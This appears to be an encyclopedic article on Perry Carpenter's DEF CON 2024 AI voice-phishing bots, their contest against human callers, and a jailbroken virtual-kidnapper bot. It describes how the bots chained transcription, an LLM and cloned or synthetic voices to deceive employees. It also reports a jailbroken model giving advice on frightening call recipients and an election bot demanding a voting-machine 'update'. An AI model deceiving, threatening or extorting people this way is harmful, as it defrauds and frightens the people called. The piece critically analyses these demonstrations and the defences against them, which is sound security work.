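# Perry Carpenter's DEF CON demonstrations of AI voice-phishing bots

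## Phone scams, AI callers and the DEF CON contest

In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, the security writer Perry Carpenter ran AI software that phoned employees of real companies and tried to get information about their workplaces. The software competed in front of an audience against two experienced human callers. The humans won by 50 points, although the software collected more pieces of information. The next day Carpenter demonstrated a bot that played a kidnapper demanding ransom.

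Both demonstrations concern vishing (voice phishing), which means using a phone call to trick someone into giving information or taking a harmful action. Carpenter wanted to know whether a machine could do this as well as a practiced person. Within a week of the contest, Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, answered emphatically that it could.

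### Carpenter and his employer

Carpenter started out as a computer programmer and moved into cybersecurity. He told Fowler (2026), in *Perry Carpenter KB4-CON 2026 Q&A*, that he realized about 25 years ago that however much companies spent on technology, attackers could still exploit the people who used it. He says he has no formal training in psychology, but he has read widely in behavioral science and taken classes in theatrical hypnosis and pickpocketing, which he regards as studies in managing attention.

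Carpenter led security projects at several large American companies, including Wal-Mart. He then worked as an analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, where he ran research on security awareness and how to change employees' responses to phishing. He joined KnowBe4 as Chief Evangelist and Strategy Officer in March 2017, as Sjouwerman (2017) announced in *KnowBe4 Appoints Former Gartner Research Analyst Perry Carpenter*, and still held that title during the DEF CON events. SecureWorld, a conference organizer, later listed him as Chief Human Risk Management Strategist, and he has been KnowBe4's Chief Deception Strategist since at least May 2026. He wrote *FAIK* (2024), a popular guide to deepfakes and AI-generated deception, and hosts podcasts on security and human behavior.

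KnowBe4 sells training that teaches employees to recognize scams, and simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff harmless fake scam emails to see who falls for them. KnowBe4 says more than 70,000 organizations use its products. It benefits from alarm about AI phone scams, and Carpenter helps sell its training. When KnowBe4 launched a course on deepfakes, its press release quoted him on the seriousness of the threat. His August 2024 post about the contest ends with an invitation to preorder *FAIK*. This doesn't make his account wrong, but it matters that much of the public record of the two events comes from someone who built the bots, reported their success and works for a company that profits from concern about them.

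### Why phone scams were hard to multiply

Vishing is a branch of social engineering, the practice of getting information or access by manipulating people instead of breaking into machines. Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, describe callers who pose as a bank or technical support and exploit the urgency and apparent authenticity of a live voice. The false identity and cover story are the pretext, which gives the caller a reason to ask questions.

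A single phone call can do a lot of damage. In *Let's talk Social Engineering*, an episode of Carpenter's podcast (Carpenter, 2024), Stephanie Carruthers, a social engineering specialist at IBM who goes by Snow, said the hack that disrupted the casino company MGM's business began with one. Her husband JC Carruthers, who heads the security firm Snowfensive, added that a caller can get information from an employee verbally without leaving a trace in any log file. Caller ID offers little protection, since callers can fake the number.

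The drawback of phone scams for criminals was labor. A scammer can send one phishing email to a million addresses at almost no extra cost, but a phone call occupies a human caller throughout, and the caller has to improvise, stay in character and cope with refusals. Gangs that wanted to make many calls therefore had to hire and house large numbers of people. JC Carruthers told McKay, in *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks*, that this also makes scam call centers vulnerable, because they occupy a physical place that investigators can find and work with local authorities to close. Software that makes the calls itself would remove the need for both the callers and the building.

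In the summer of 2024 it was still unclear whether software could do the job, and even the Carrutherses disagreed. When they spoke to Carpenter about a month before DEF CON, Snow expected AI to make attacks faster and larger in scale, but she doubted that it could yet run a whole campaign unaided and thought it lacked the emotional intelligence of a good caller. She said she would love to see the idea tested. JC disagreed with her and expected the effect on ordinary users to be devastating. In August the two of them competed as the human side in the DEF CON contest against Carpenter's bots.

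The phone still appeals to attackers. *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) cites Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which found that attackers who paired fake texts with phone calls succeeded 40 percent more often than those who used ordinary phishing emails.

### How a vishing bot holds a conversation

A vishing bot is software that conducts a scam call by itself. It consists of several programs linked in a chain.

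Suppose the bot has introduced itself as the IT department and asked an employee which operating system she uses, and she says that it is probably Windows but she would have to look. A speech-recognition program turns her words into text and sends it to a large language model (LLM), the AI system that composes the reply. The LLM works from the conversation so far and from written instructions about the role it should play and the information it should get. A text-to-speech program converts its reply, perhaps an offer to wait while she checks, into audio, and the phone service plays it to her. The cycle repeats when she next speaks.

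Figueiredo and Carvalho built a research system, ViKing, that places an LLM between speech-to-text and text-to-speech modules. The slides for a talk by Carpenter, in *Reality Hijacked*, show much the same arrangement: a transcription service, a language model, a real-time AI voice and a commercial service for automating call centers. All four have ordinary uses, and a business needs the same parts to answer its customers' calls by machine.

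An AI voice-phishing bot uses an LLM to respond to what the listener says, while an older robocall plays the same recording regardless. If an employee asks the caller's name, makes a joke or objects that the IT department never phones on a Friday, the LLM can produce a reply that fits the bot's cover story.

The weak point of the chain is latency, the delay between the end of a person's sentence and the start of the bot's reply. Every step adds to it: the software must judge that the person has finished and not just paused, complete the transcription, generate an answer and begin to speak. Wintermeyer reported in *Vishing* that this often took several seconds at DEF CON's 2025 contest for bots. Wintermeyer compares a phone call to ping-pong, where the exchange stops feeling natural if the return comes too late. A three-second gap would go unnoticed in a written chat, but on the phone it can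 prompt a puzzled "hello?", and the person may start talking again just as the bot's answer arrives. Developers shorten the wait by overlapping the stages, for instance by transcribing speech while the person is still talking.

The voice can be of two kinds, which press coverage often confuses. A synthetic voice is any computer-generated voice, and it need not resemble anyone in particular. A voice clone is a synthetic voice made to sound like a specific person, and making one requires a sample of that person's speech. Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security firm Cygenta, told Page that 12 seconds of audio can be enough for a very convincing clone, and sometimes as little as five.

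Whether a scammer needs to imitate a specific person's voice depends on the pretext. An employee at a large company has usually never heard the person who claims to be calling from the help desk, so any plausible voice will do. A caller who pretends to be the employee's boss or son has to match a voice she knows. A bot that fools office workers by posing as the help desk has therefore shown that it can hold a believable conversation, but not that it can impersonate someone they know.

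### The contest in the booth

DEF CON has hosted live social engineering contests for well over a decade. Chris Hadnagy had run the competition since 2010 when The Christian Science Monitor interviewed him, and its audiences had grown so large that they violated fire codes. Snow and JC Carruthers later took over, and 2024 was their third year in charge. The contest now takes place in the conference's Social Engineering Community Village, which deals purely with the human side of security, according to its DEF CON listing. Snow expected the village's room to seat about 400 people in 2024.

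In the main competition, teams of one to three people each receive a target company well before the conference. The targets are real businesses. They were real estate companies in the Carrutherses' first year and pizza chains in the second. The teams spend weeks searching public sources for useful details, such as phone numbers, internal jargon or employees' online complaints. They also decide whom to call and what pretext to use. Coaches help them prepare, and judges score the research as well as the calls.

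At DEF CON each team enters a soundproof booth and has 22 minutes to make as many calls as it can, while the audience listens over loudspeakers. Contestants work from a list of objectives, also known as flags: pieces of information or actions that earn points. Snow put the number at about 25. Typical ones include:

- the operating system, web browser and antivirus software on the employee's computer
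- whether the employee works from home, and how staff log in
- what employee badges look like, and how the company disposes of old ones
- how staff lock up at night, and whether there are guards or cameras
- what security training employees receive
- getting the employee to open a particular web address, which in the contest leads to a harmless page of joke error messages

Most of these details look trivial, and the organizers choose them partly for that reason. JC Carruthers told Carpenter that each is harmless alone, but that a professional can see how they would combine. An attacker who knows a company's antivirus software and operating system can prepare a better attack, and an employee who opens an unfamiliar address at a stranger's request might have opened a malicious one. Some flags are worth more points than others, so a team can win with fewer flags than its rival.

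Much depends on the pretext. In Snow's experience, the most reliable one is also the dullest, a call from the IT help desk about a computer that needs an update. One contestant was more inventive and posed as a wrestling promoter bringing Mexican *lucha libre* to the American Southwest, which gave him a natural reason to ask a commercial real estate firm about the security of its buildings. JC recalled that people tended to hang up on contestants who claimed to be students conducting a survey.

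Human callers do well in this setting. Wintermeyer, who watched the 2025 competition, estimated that about 30 percent of the calls ended quickly with nothing gained, while the rest produced useful information. That is one observer's impression, but it provides a rough standard for judging bots. Many employees will answer a stranger's questions if the story is reasonable, whether the caller is a person or a bot. Snow told Friedlander, in *Inside DEF CON’s Social Engineering Village*, that her favorite moments are when an employee becomes suspicious and stops the caller, and the audience applauds.

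The rules keep the calls well short of a real attack. Contestants may not ask for passwords or other credentials, or for personal data. They also may not pose as the police or other outside authorities, or use pretexts that rely on fear. The ban on fear excludes one of the most common tactics of actual scammers, and it would have ruled out Carpenter's kidnapping bot.

Nobody may record the calls, because JC says it would be illegal wiretapping. McKay agreed not to report their details. The organizers do not warn the companies beforehand, because a warning could change how employees respond, and they do not tell the companies afterwards, so that no one gets into trouble for picking up the phone.

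These last rules protect the employees, but they also limit what anyone can establish later. Outsiders cannot replay a call to check how natural a bot sounded. Nobody interviews the people who answered, so any claim that they mistook a bot for a human has to be based on how they behaved during the call.

The official 2024 program listed the main competition for Friday and hinted at further surprises. One of these was a separate match on Saturday between Carpenter's bots and the Carrutherses, in which each side had the usual 22 minutes.

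### The bots' first public showing

Carpenter had already shown the bots in May 2024, in an online talk for his employer, KnowBe4. The talk's page, *Reality Hijacked* (2024), advertises an hour of demonstrations showing how easily consumer-grade tools can produce "weapons-grade deceptions", and recommends security awareness training as part of the defense.

The talk covered AI-generated voices and video, ways of manipulating language models, and disinformation. Carpenter argued in his slides that anyone could now produce convincing deceptions that once required governments or professionals, and that people could no longer trust their natural ability to tell real from fake. The vishing bots appear late in the presentation, as an example of several commercial tools working together without any safeguard that covers the combination. The slides introduce two callers, one that offers to help and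 one with an urgent message about the listener's daughter. Three months later in Las Vegas, Carpenter used the first idea at the contest booth and the second in his talk on virtual kidnapping.

People watching a webinar can see that a bot keeps up its side of a conversation, but not whether it would deceive anyone, because they know from the start that the caller is a machine. According to Carpenter, the bots had never spoken to an unsuspecting person before the contest in August.

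## The 2024 contest between Carpenter's bots and human callers

The match took place on Saturday, August 10, 2024. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, says the organizers created the event just for his experiment and called it the John Henry Competition. In American folklore, John Henry drove steel by hand and died from the effort of beating a steam-powered rock drill in a race.

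Carpenter ran the bots with Lisa Flynn, a doctoral candidate at the University of Oulu in Finland whom ITWeb describes as a human systems engineer. She had run several technology start-ups before she took up AI and security. In *Paradox*, a podcast episode released four days before the match (Glanden, 2024), Flynn described an exhibition outside the main competition, with two kinds of bot. Carpenter's would show what anybody could build with a decent prompt and no programming. Flynn was building the other on one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. She called it Lynn the Finn, her "digital twin", and planned to load it with material on social engineering and personality types. It would also be able to change accents, because a contestant with a southern accent had done well the year before.

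It is unclear how much of this plan was used in the booth. On his podcast, Carpenter said that he and Flynn had prepared a number of pretexts and combined them with chatbots he had been developing for several months. He did not mention Lynn the Finn there or in his post.

Their opponents were the hosts, Snow and JC Carruthers. The couple had not competed in the booth for almost 11 years, McKay reported, but they do this work for a living and knew the contest from running it. Both sides were confident. Flynn told Glanden that she did not think humans could compete with software that could draw on so much knowledge at once. Snow later told Kosinski, in *Scam (increasingly) likely*, that she went into the match "really cocky", sure that the AI voice would start fumbling or asking weird questions.

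### More flags, fewer points

The objectives and points here are the ones Carpenter published. The averages follow from them and from the 22 minutes that each side had.

| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 17 | 12 |
| Points | 1,450 | 1,500 |
| Points per objective | about 85 | 125 |
| Time per objective | about 78 seconds | 110 seconds |

The bots collected flags so quickly that everyone in the room, including the other contestants, assumed the bots had won. But the humans' flags were worth nearly 50% more on average. One more flag of average value would have taken the bots to about 1,535 points, and at their pace they would have needed little more than a minute to get it.

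Carpenter attributes the humans' win to their pretext, which he calls amazing but does not describe. It let them ask for high-value flags at the start of a call, while the bots built up to theirs. The order matters because an employee who has to go or becomes suspicious can end the call before the caller reaches the most valuable request.

Carpenter thinks the bots lost on strategy, which he can write into a prompt. He said on his podcast that hindsight would let him re-engineer the prompts and pretexts to make a more effective bot. Instructing a bot to ask for the valuable things first would be easy, but it is harder to predict whether employees would hand them over. The human callers had years of practice at making a big request in the first minute, before building any rapport, and the bots did not try it.

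People had also planned the calls on both sides, so the match tested how well software could carry out a conversation that Carpenter and Flynn had designed. It did not settle Snow's doubt about whole campaigns, but the bots did better on emotional intelligence than she had expected. Carpenter said they bantered, joked and improvised to keep people on the line.

### What the bots cost to build

Carpenter says he built the system entirely from commercial services that anyone can subscribe to for $0 to $20 a month each. If he used the same four kinds of service shown in his May slides, the subscriptions cost at most $80 a month. That figure excludes his months of work on the bots, and he does not say whether phone time cost extra. But a gang that copied a finished design would avoid much of that work, and even several times $80 a month is much less than one human caller's wages.

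The prompts were also modest, at about 1,500 words each, and written in what Carpenter calls a very straightforward style. He truthfully told the model that it was competing in the vishing contest at DEF CON, and he did not have to jailbreak it, that is, get it to ignore its built-in restrictions. The match therefore shows little about how the same model would have responded to an openly criminal request.

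Carpenter considers the gap he had pointed out in May more important, namely that no safeguard covers the services in combination. He says that each service stayed within its supplier's rules and that the danger came from linking them, "each without the other knowing". He made the same argument in *AI, Deepfakes, and the Future of Financial Deception* (Carpenter, 2025), his prepared remarks for a committee that advises the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator.

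The argument applies to some suppliers more than others. A synthetic-voice company receives lines of text to read aloud, and a friendly offer to check someone's software looks harmless in isolation. The language model company receives the whole prompt, which in this case revealed the purpose by naming a vishing competition.

### How much one match can prove

Carpenter used the word "proved" in the title of his post and again in his remarks to the SEC committee, where he said he had proved that AI scambots are "just as effective (if not more effective)" as seasoned social engineers. He cited only his own post as evidence.

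He is right in the sense that a single success can prove something is possible. Cheap software phoned strangers at work, kept them talking and got 17 objectives from them in 22 minutes, which few people could have confidently predicted.

A comparison with skilled humans needs more than one session per side, because the result depends heavily on who picks up the phone. Two high-school students who competed in 2025 told Friedlander that the first person they reached refused at once, while the next answered all their questions without checking who they were. One obliging employee can also supply several flags, so 17 flags may represent only a handful of willing people. Carpenter does not report how many people either side called or how many hung up. With 50 points between the sides, one different employee could have changed the winner. His podcast description, "pretty much even", fits the result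 better than the one he gave the SEC.

The operators' role also affects how to interpret the bots' score. Before the contest, Flynn told Glanden that somebody outside the booth handles the dialing, and that once the bots were running she and Carpenter would be "hands off" and could only sit and watch. Afterwards Carpenter said only that the two of them were "running the bots", which could mean anything from pressing a start button to steering the session. Snow noticed that the bots used different voices and tactics for different calls. In his accounts, Carpenter doesn't say whether he and Flynn fixed the sequence beforehand or picked the next voice or pretext based on how the last call had gone. If they picked as they went, some of the score reflects their judgment.

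The contest was not a Turing test, despite the claim that the bots "passed the Turing test". In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The judge knows that one of them is a machine and can ask anything that might expose it. The employees who answered the phone in August 2024 had no such warning and no reason to examine whether the caller was human, so they were much easier to fool. The contest was arguably a better test of fraud, though, since a scammer's victims are not on the lookout for machines either.

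Carpenter wrote that the people called had "no inkling" they were talking to a machine. Even this milder claim goes beyond the evidence, because he could observe only that none of them acted hesitantly. An employee might well have noticed something odd about the voice and kept answering out of politeness, or taken it for another of the automated systems that companies already use. Without interviews or recordings, nobody can tell whether this happened.

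An audience also heard the calls, and Snow, who had good reason to listen for flaws, thought the bots did a "fantastic" job. Snow's opinion supports Carpenter's account of how convincing the calls sounded, but it doesn't show what the people who answered them were thinking.

Better data may exist. JC Carruthers told McKay that two academic experts had listened behind the scenes at that year's contest to collect data. It is unclear whether they listened to the John Henry match as well as the main competition, and no published results from them have been found.

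The most alarming claim in Carpenter's post is that AI callers could talk to thousands of targets at once, around the clock, without tiring or stumbling. This is a projection, since a referee controls the phone line in the village and Carpenter does not report that his bots made any calls in parallel. It is reasonable up to a point, because software can be copied, unlike an experienced caller. But thousands of simultaneous calls would cost far more than a few subscriptions, and phone companies and AI suppliers might notice the traffic and cut it off. The bots' success rate might also drop without two specialists preparing the pretexts for one short session.

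The later remarks to the SEC committee also claim slightly more than Carpenter's post from the week after the match. They describe a system that used "cloned voices" and impersonated trusted individuals, and the post mentions neither. Flynn's digital twin might account for the "cloned voices" if it spoke in her voice, but she did not tell Glanden that it would.

### "Oh no"

Snow changed her mind within the first few calls. "When I heard it start making calls, I was like, 'Oh no,'" she told Kosinski. The bots got people to describe their computer systems and even to visit websites, one of the riskier things an employee can do for a stranger. She was struck most by how little a criminal would have to do. She said a person could step back and let the computer handle the calls, which she found "pretty terrifying". She guessed that if the village repeated the match every year, the AI would eventually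 outpace the humans.

Her testimony carries some weight because she had predicted the opposite, was on the winning side, and had no bot of her own to promote. But she also has an interest in the matter. IBM, which sells security services, employs both her and Kosinski, and his article leads into advertisements for those services.

JC Carruthers had less reason to change his view because he had expected AI to be devastating all along. After the match, he warned McKay that AI tools would let scammers work at scale without a call center for investigators to find. "We can't sit on our haunches," he said. "The attackers aren't." The match could not show that criminals were already doing this, but it made his warning more plausible than it had been in July.

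The match received little press coverage. McKay's article for IT Brew, a trade publication for technology staff, came out a month later and appears to be the only report of the match by a news outlet with no connection to the contestants. McKay wrote that the humans "managed to eke out a victory this time". Most of the article covers the main competition, with a few paragraphs on the John Henry match near the end. The security newsletter tl;dr sec mentioned Carpenter in one sentence of a round-up of AI talks, describing how he had combined language models and voice systems into a tool for live phone scams.

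Almost everything else came from participants or their employers. Carpenter wrote about the match for KnowBe4 and described it on his podcast. IBM published Kosinski's article on its website, and IBM's *John Henry vs. the chatbot* is a podcast episode about Snow's experience. These accounts agree on the main facts, and the two sides had opposite reasons to slant them, so there is little reason to doubt the outcome. But no outsider has examined how the bots worked or what happened on each call.

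The organizers built on the result by holding a contest between bots the next year. *Hacking the Human Voice*, by the winning firm, DirectDefense, lists Carpenter and Snow among the judges.

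## The virtual-kidnapping bot, cloned voices and Carpenter's warnings

On Sunday, August 11, the morning after the match, Carpenter gave a talk called "My Conversations with a GenAI-Powered Virtual Kidnapper". The AI Village (2024), the part of DEF CON devoted to the security of AI systems, scheduled it for half an hour. In his abstract, which appears in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*, Carpenter warned people to stay away if a "violent and profane chatbot" would offend them.

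The bot acted out a virtual kidnapping, a scam in which the caller falsely claims to have kidnapped a relative and demands ransom. Unlike the contest bots, it ran on a jailbroken model. On his podcast a few weeks later, Carpenter said he had shown the audience how violent and profane it could be.

Everyone in the room knew that the kidnapper was software and that nobody was missing. The talk could therefore show what a commercially available model will generate, but not whether a frightened parent would believe it or pay. The contest bots had called unsuspecting people. Testing a kidnapping bot that way would be unethical, so researchers have to work on a small scale. *It Really Worked!* imitated scams that use a familiar cloned voice and a trusted caller ID, with seven pairs of relatives or friends. The participants could describe what the call was like, but there were too few of them to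 give a reliable success rate.

### The kidnapper and the hostage

Real virtual-kidnapping calls often involve two voices, the supposed victim's and the kidnapper's. Dark Reading's *Virtual Kidnapping* describes a call to Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, from an unknown number. She heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter crying. A man then came on the line, threatened to drug and assault the girl, and demanded a million dollars in cash. Dark Reading reports that the daughter's voice was an AI clone, but it cites no technical examination of the call. A terrified parent might accept a poorer likeness than a calm one would.

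Carpenter's bot played the kidnapper, who is a stranger to the family, so any menacing voice will do. Carpenter doesn't mention cloning a hostage's voice in any of his accounts of the talk. The kidnapper does have to keep up the pressure, answer questions and haggle. Craig Gibson of the security company Trend Micro told Dark Reading that language models already let criminals negotiate in languages they speak badly or not at all. A bot that handled the whole conversation would also remove the need for a human negotiator.

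The written accounts make it hard to judge how well Carpenter's kidnapper bot negotiated, but he later played a related bot on another of his podcasts. In March 2025, in *Speaking of Deception*, Amadeus and Carpenter (2025) listened to a jailbroken bot that Carpenter had made shortly before the 2024 American election. It claimed that millions of lives were at stake and ordered a polling-station worker to install an "update" on the voting machines. Carpenter, playing the worker, replied that he didn't think he had a way to do that. The bot stressed how serious the situation was and repeated the demand. Carpenter then stopped the call, conceding that it sounded fabricated but adding that he could make it a hundred times worse. Threatening language was evidently easy to produce, but the short exchange gives no sign that the bot could adapt when a threat didn't work. A competent human extortionist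 would probably have asked who did have access.

### Interviewing the bot

While testing the kidnapper bot, Carpenter got it to drop its role a couple of times. He then asked it how to make his prompts more effective and the scenarios scarier for the person on the phone. When he took the talk to RSAC 2025, a large security-industry conference, he promised in the abstract for *Conversations with a GenAI-Powered Virtual Kidnapper (and Other Scambots)* a way of "probing chatbots' internal logic" during simulated threats.

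That is an overstatement, because an LLM generates a plausible explanation of itself the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match what produced its earlier replies. Its suggestions for a scarier call might still work, but Carpenter would have had to try them to find out. In Carpenter's account, the model also kept helping after it had stopped playing a character. This is more troubling, because its makers might excuse violent dialogue as fiction, but advice on how to frighten people more effectively is harder to excuse.

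### What the suppliers could see

The abstract for the DEF CON talk also included Carpenter's argument that services that are harmless alone can cause harm when combined. In his statement to the SEC's committee, he gave the example of an LLM that writes investment advice with no indication that a voice service is reading it out on fraudulent calls. He concluded that "no single component is responsible for the resulting harm".

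This is less convincing for the kidnapper bot than for the polite help-desk bot. The language-model company received the jailbreak attempt and the violent dialogue that followed. The voice company received each threat as text to be read aloud. Either could have searched for such material and suspended the account. A phone company normally doesn't monitor what callers say, but it can notice a new customer who makes hundreds of short calls to strangers.

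Such checks would sometimes be wrong. Novelists and game studios also send threatening dialogue to voice services, and a supplier that sees only the text cannot easily tell a radio play from an extortion attempt. Carpenter is right that each company has to guess at the rest of the operation, but it can still catch some abuse. His demonstrations don't show how much, because they involved a few bots and very few calls.

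Scam bots have also become easier to build since Carpenter first made the argument. In the March 2025 episode, he showed that ElevenLabs, a company whose voice tools he often uses, had begun to offer one product that combined a bot's instructions, its voice and a connection to the phone network. He doubted that anyone still needed a custom system like his. But the combined product also lets one company see the bot's written purpose, voice and outgoing calls together. Users still had to bring an account with a separate phone-service company. Carpenter thought investigators could trace that account fairly easily, although he expected a determined caller to find a way around this.

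### Whose voice was it?

The March 2025 episode also clears up most of the confusion about cloning in the contest. In it, Carpenter opened the settings of a bot he said he had used there, and its voice was a clone of Taylor Swift.

The bot gave an invented name and said it worked in the IT department of a hotel chain. It didn't claim to be Taylor Swift. Carpenter's mention of "cloned voices" to the SEC committee was therefore true of at least one bot, but it was misleading beside the claim that the system could "impersonate trusted individuals". A listener would think the bot copied someone the employee knew, when the employee was actually supposed to trust the caller's job title.

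The Swift voice shows that a clone can take part in a live, automated conversation. A bot could technically use the voice of an employee's boss instead, though someone who knows the boss would be harder to fool.

Carpenter's co-host, the voice actor Mason Amadeus, gave a rough idea of the difficulty when he cloned his own voice during the episode. He used about 30 seconds of speech and ElevenLabs, on a plan he said cost $50 a year. He had the clone ask listeners to send him all their cryptocurrency. Amadeus adjusted the settings and tried again, but Carpenter, who knows him well, said he wouldn't have taken the voice for Amadeus's. Amadeus thought it might pass over a phone line with a more believable script, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

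A clone that Carpenter had prepared in advance was far better. He used speech from a conference appearance by Lisa Plaggemier, executive director of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, to make her appear to promote a new crypto coin. Amadeus thought it sounded very real. ElevenLabs' own detector also missed it. The tool gave an unedited clip a 98 percent probability of having come from the company's software, but gave the clip that Carpenter had edited only 2 percent. A scammer could use an edited recording for a fake advertisement or a few seconds of a hostage's voice, but could not do the same editing during a live conversation.

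Emotion was another problem. For a public-service announcement about scams, Amadeus needed the voice of a daughter calling her father after a car accident. He acted the line himself, with growing desperation over several takes, and used software to turn his performance into a young woman's voice. Carpenter still found it a little flat until they added background sound. In early 2025, two practiced users of these tools still relied on a human performance to portray a distressed relative, a part Carpenter's kidnapping bot had not attempted.

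### Other voice clones at DEF CON

A year before Carpenter's talk, Gal Zror of the security company CyberArk impersonated real people live at DEF CON. IT Brew's *At DEF CON 31, deepfakes go real time* describes how he took on the face and voice of CyberArk's chairman, Udi Mokady, and then of DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss. As Moss, he announced that the conference was canceled. Zror, who says he is not a machine-learning expert, learned the technique over a few months. He needed one minute of audio and a few minutes of video, and the voice took a few hours to prepare and the face a few days. The deepfake lagged slightly, and a hand passing in front of his face could spoil the illusion.

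Zror used open-source software, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, so no AI supplier can notice misuse. That makes his method a harder case for Carpenter's argument than Carpenter's own bots. But Zror did all the talking himself, so a criminal who copied him could disguise their voice but wouldn't save any labor. Carpenter's bots did save labor, and they had little need for a disguise.

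People who make clones give very different figures for the audio they need. Jessica Barker estimated as little as five seconds, Amadeus used 30 seconds and Zror used a minute. *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime* (Lasa, Alobera and López, 2025), written for a security firm that sells simulated attacks, gives five minutes as the requirement for a realistic clone. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because a clone good enough for one shouted sentence may not fool the person's sister in a conversation.

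Fooling a voice-verification system is different from fooling a relative, because the system compares acoustic features and doesn't assess whether a sudden request for money is plausible. TheTVDB's *Exploiting Voice Cloning in Adversarial Simulation* (2024) gives the abstract of another DEF CON talk from Carpenter's year, in which the speaker planned to show a clone of their own voice passing several institutions' verification systems.

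Katherine Rackliffe, a recent graduate of Brigham Young University, spoke about cloned voices in phone scams at DEF CON in 2025. Conference Intel's *Cloned Vishing* describes her talk as evidence that such clones are alarmingly effective in targeted attacks, but gives neither the number of participants nor a success rate. A machine-written review on the same page calls her sample narrow. Without those figures, readers can't tell from her study how much a familiar voice adds to a scam that already has a good pretext.

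### Carpenter's advice to regulators and companies

Carpenter said the kidnapping talk was standing room only and that people spilled over into the neighboring village. He wrote that companies and vendors contacted him in the following days to learn about his methods and the weaknesses behind them. He didn't name the companies or vendors, or say what they did with the information.

The abstract for the RSAC version opened with the claim that "anyone can build an AI scambot". Given the all-in-one products available by 2025, that was broadly true of a basic bot, but not of a good one. Amadeus, speaking about creative work with AI voices, had called it a fool's errand to expect good results without production skills, and Carpenter had agreed.

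On March 6, 2025, Carpenter took the warning to people with some influence over policy, in a statement to the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee. He said that criminals operate in an "exploitation zone", the growing gap between what technology can do and how quickly people and institutions adapt to it. He supported this with two surveys. In one, 25.9 percent of executives said that their organizations had experienced a deepfake incident. In the other, 92 percent of companies had lost money to a deepfake. Carpenter presented the second figure simply as an even higher number, but a company cannot lose money to a deepfake without experiencing one, so the surveys must have used different questions or covered very different companies.

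Carpenter asked the SEC to set up a task force on AI financial fraud, press companies to disclose their use of AI more clearly, and require financial institutions to adopt fraud detection designed for AI. He said businesses should train employees, verify risky transactions through more than one channel, and plan for deepfake incidents. Training, which his employer sells, came first on that list. To show that education works, he cited a one-hour course that raised older adults' accuracy at distinguishing true news from false news from 64 to 85 percent. The gain is large, but people judging news stories have time to think, which virtual kidnappers try to deny their victims.

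None of these proposals addresses the gap that Carpenter had presented as his main discovery. He did not propose that language-model, voice and phone companies share warnings about suspicious customers or check how customers combine their services. The SEC may have been the wrong body to ask, since it regulates financial markets.

### The gap for office phones

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets most of the rules on the calls themselves. In February 2024, it declared AI-generated voices in scam robocalls illegal after robocalls that faked President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, according to Axios' *FCC bans AI voices in robocalls after scams linked to North Texas* (2024).

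The ban is narrower than it sounds. It applies an older law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, to AI voices. The act forbids calls to "any residential telephone line" in an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's prior consent, with some exceptions (FCC, 2024). IAPP's *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls* notes that calls to wireless numbers can also require consent, and that the rules differ for business lines. An employee's cell phone therefore has protection that her desk landline generally lacks. The hotel front desk targeted in Carpenter's podcast example probably also answers on a business line.

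The gap matters less for scams, because fraud and extortion are crimes on any phone. A consent rule helps mainly by simplifying the authorities' case, since they need to show only that someone used an artificial voice without permission. Later in 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed requiring callers to disclose that a call is AI-generated. Legitimate companies would probably comply, but a fake kidnapper would not.

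### Slowing down

By 2026 Carpenter was describing the threat in more measured terms. In August 2024 he had written that "weapons-grade deception capabilities" were within reach of virtually anyone with an internet connection. In May 2026 he told Fowler that deepfake scams that cost companies millions "take a lot of work", and that scammers will always prefer the least effort for the best payout. He now expected a lot of low-grade deception that wears away people's trust, and one or two weapons-grade operations planned over weeks or months. This view fits his demonstrations better, since the cheap bots pursued small pieces of information and the convincing clone took careful editing.

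Carpenter also remained doubtful about software that detects fakes. He told Fowler that detectors will probably never be completely reliable and that he would look for a way around any detector once he knew how it worked. On the weekend of his kidnapping talk, a lab in the AI Village let visitors turn themselves into celebrities on live video, then ran a detector backed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Axios' *Deepfakes are easy to make, but also easy to detect* (2024) described the experiment as partly encouraging because detection was improving too. Forgers were also improving. Brandon Kovacs, who had helped with the lab, was due back at the village in August 2026 to demonstrate both video and voice cloning live, according to *AI Village at DEF CON 34* (2026), published by his employer, Bishop Fox.

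He advises people to slow down and ask a critical question, either of themselves or of the caller. In 2023, Zror gave companies more specific advice, saying that employees should be willing to tell the chief executive they need another form of verification. A family can verify a kidnapping call by phoning the supposed hostage. DeStefano's son reached his sister by phone, but DeStefano said the voice on the first call had seemed so real that she did not initially believe her daughter was safe.

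## What later contests and experiments found about cost, realism and scale

The Social Engineering Community Village held its first Battle of the Bots in August 2025, a year after the John Henry match. The five teams included a firm that specializes in AI voice phishing and a YouTuber with nearly four million subscribers. Each team received a company to call and a list of objectives. The contestants sat in a soundproof booth, where they could manage their bots but could not speak during a call. Carpenter, Snow and Rachel Tobac, who heads the firm SocialProof Security, judged technical innovation and creativity as well as the objectives, so the result reflected more than how well each bot deceived people.

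The winning team, two consultants from DirectDefense, used a commercial platform that businesses rent to automate customer calls. They gave their bot three personalities and built a control panel for choosing the target and switching personalities. The bot did all the talking, but people still made some tactical decisions.

DirectDefense reports that its bots replied in under 0.8 seconds, and that one persuaded a person to open a test web address and read back the error code. But Wintermeyer, who was in the audience, noticed long delays, bots that kept repeating the same question, and one bot that insulted the person it had called. Some teams blamed the pauses on the phone connection.

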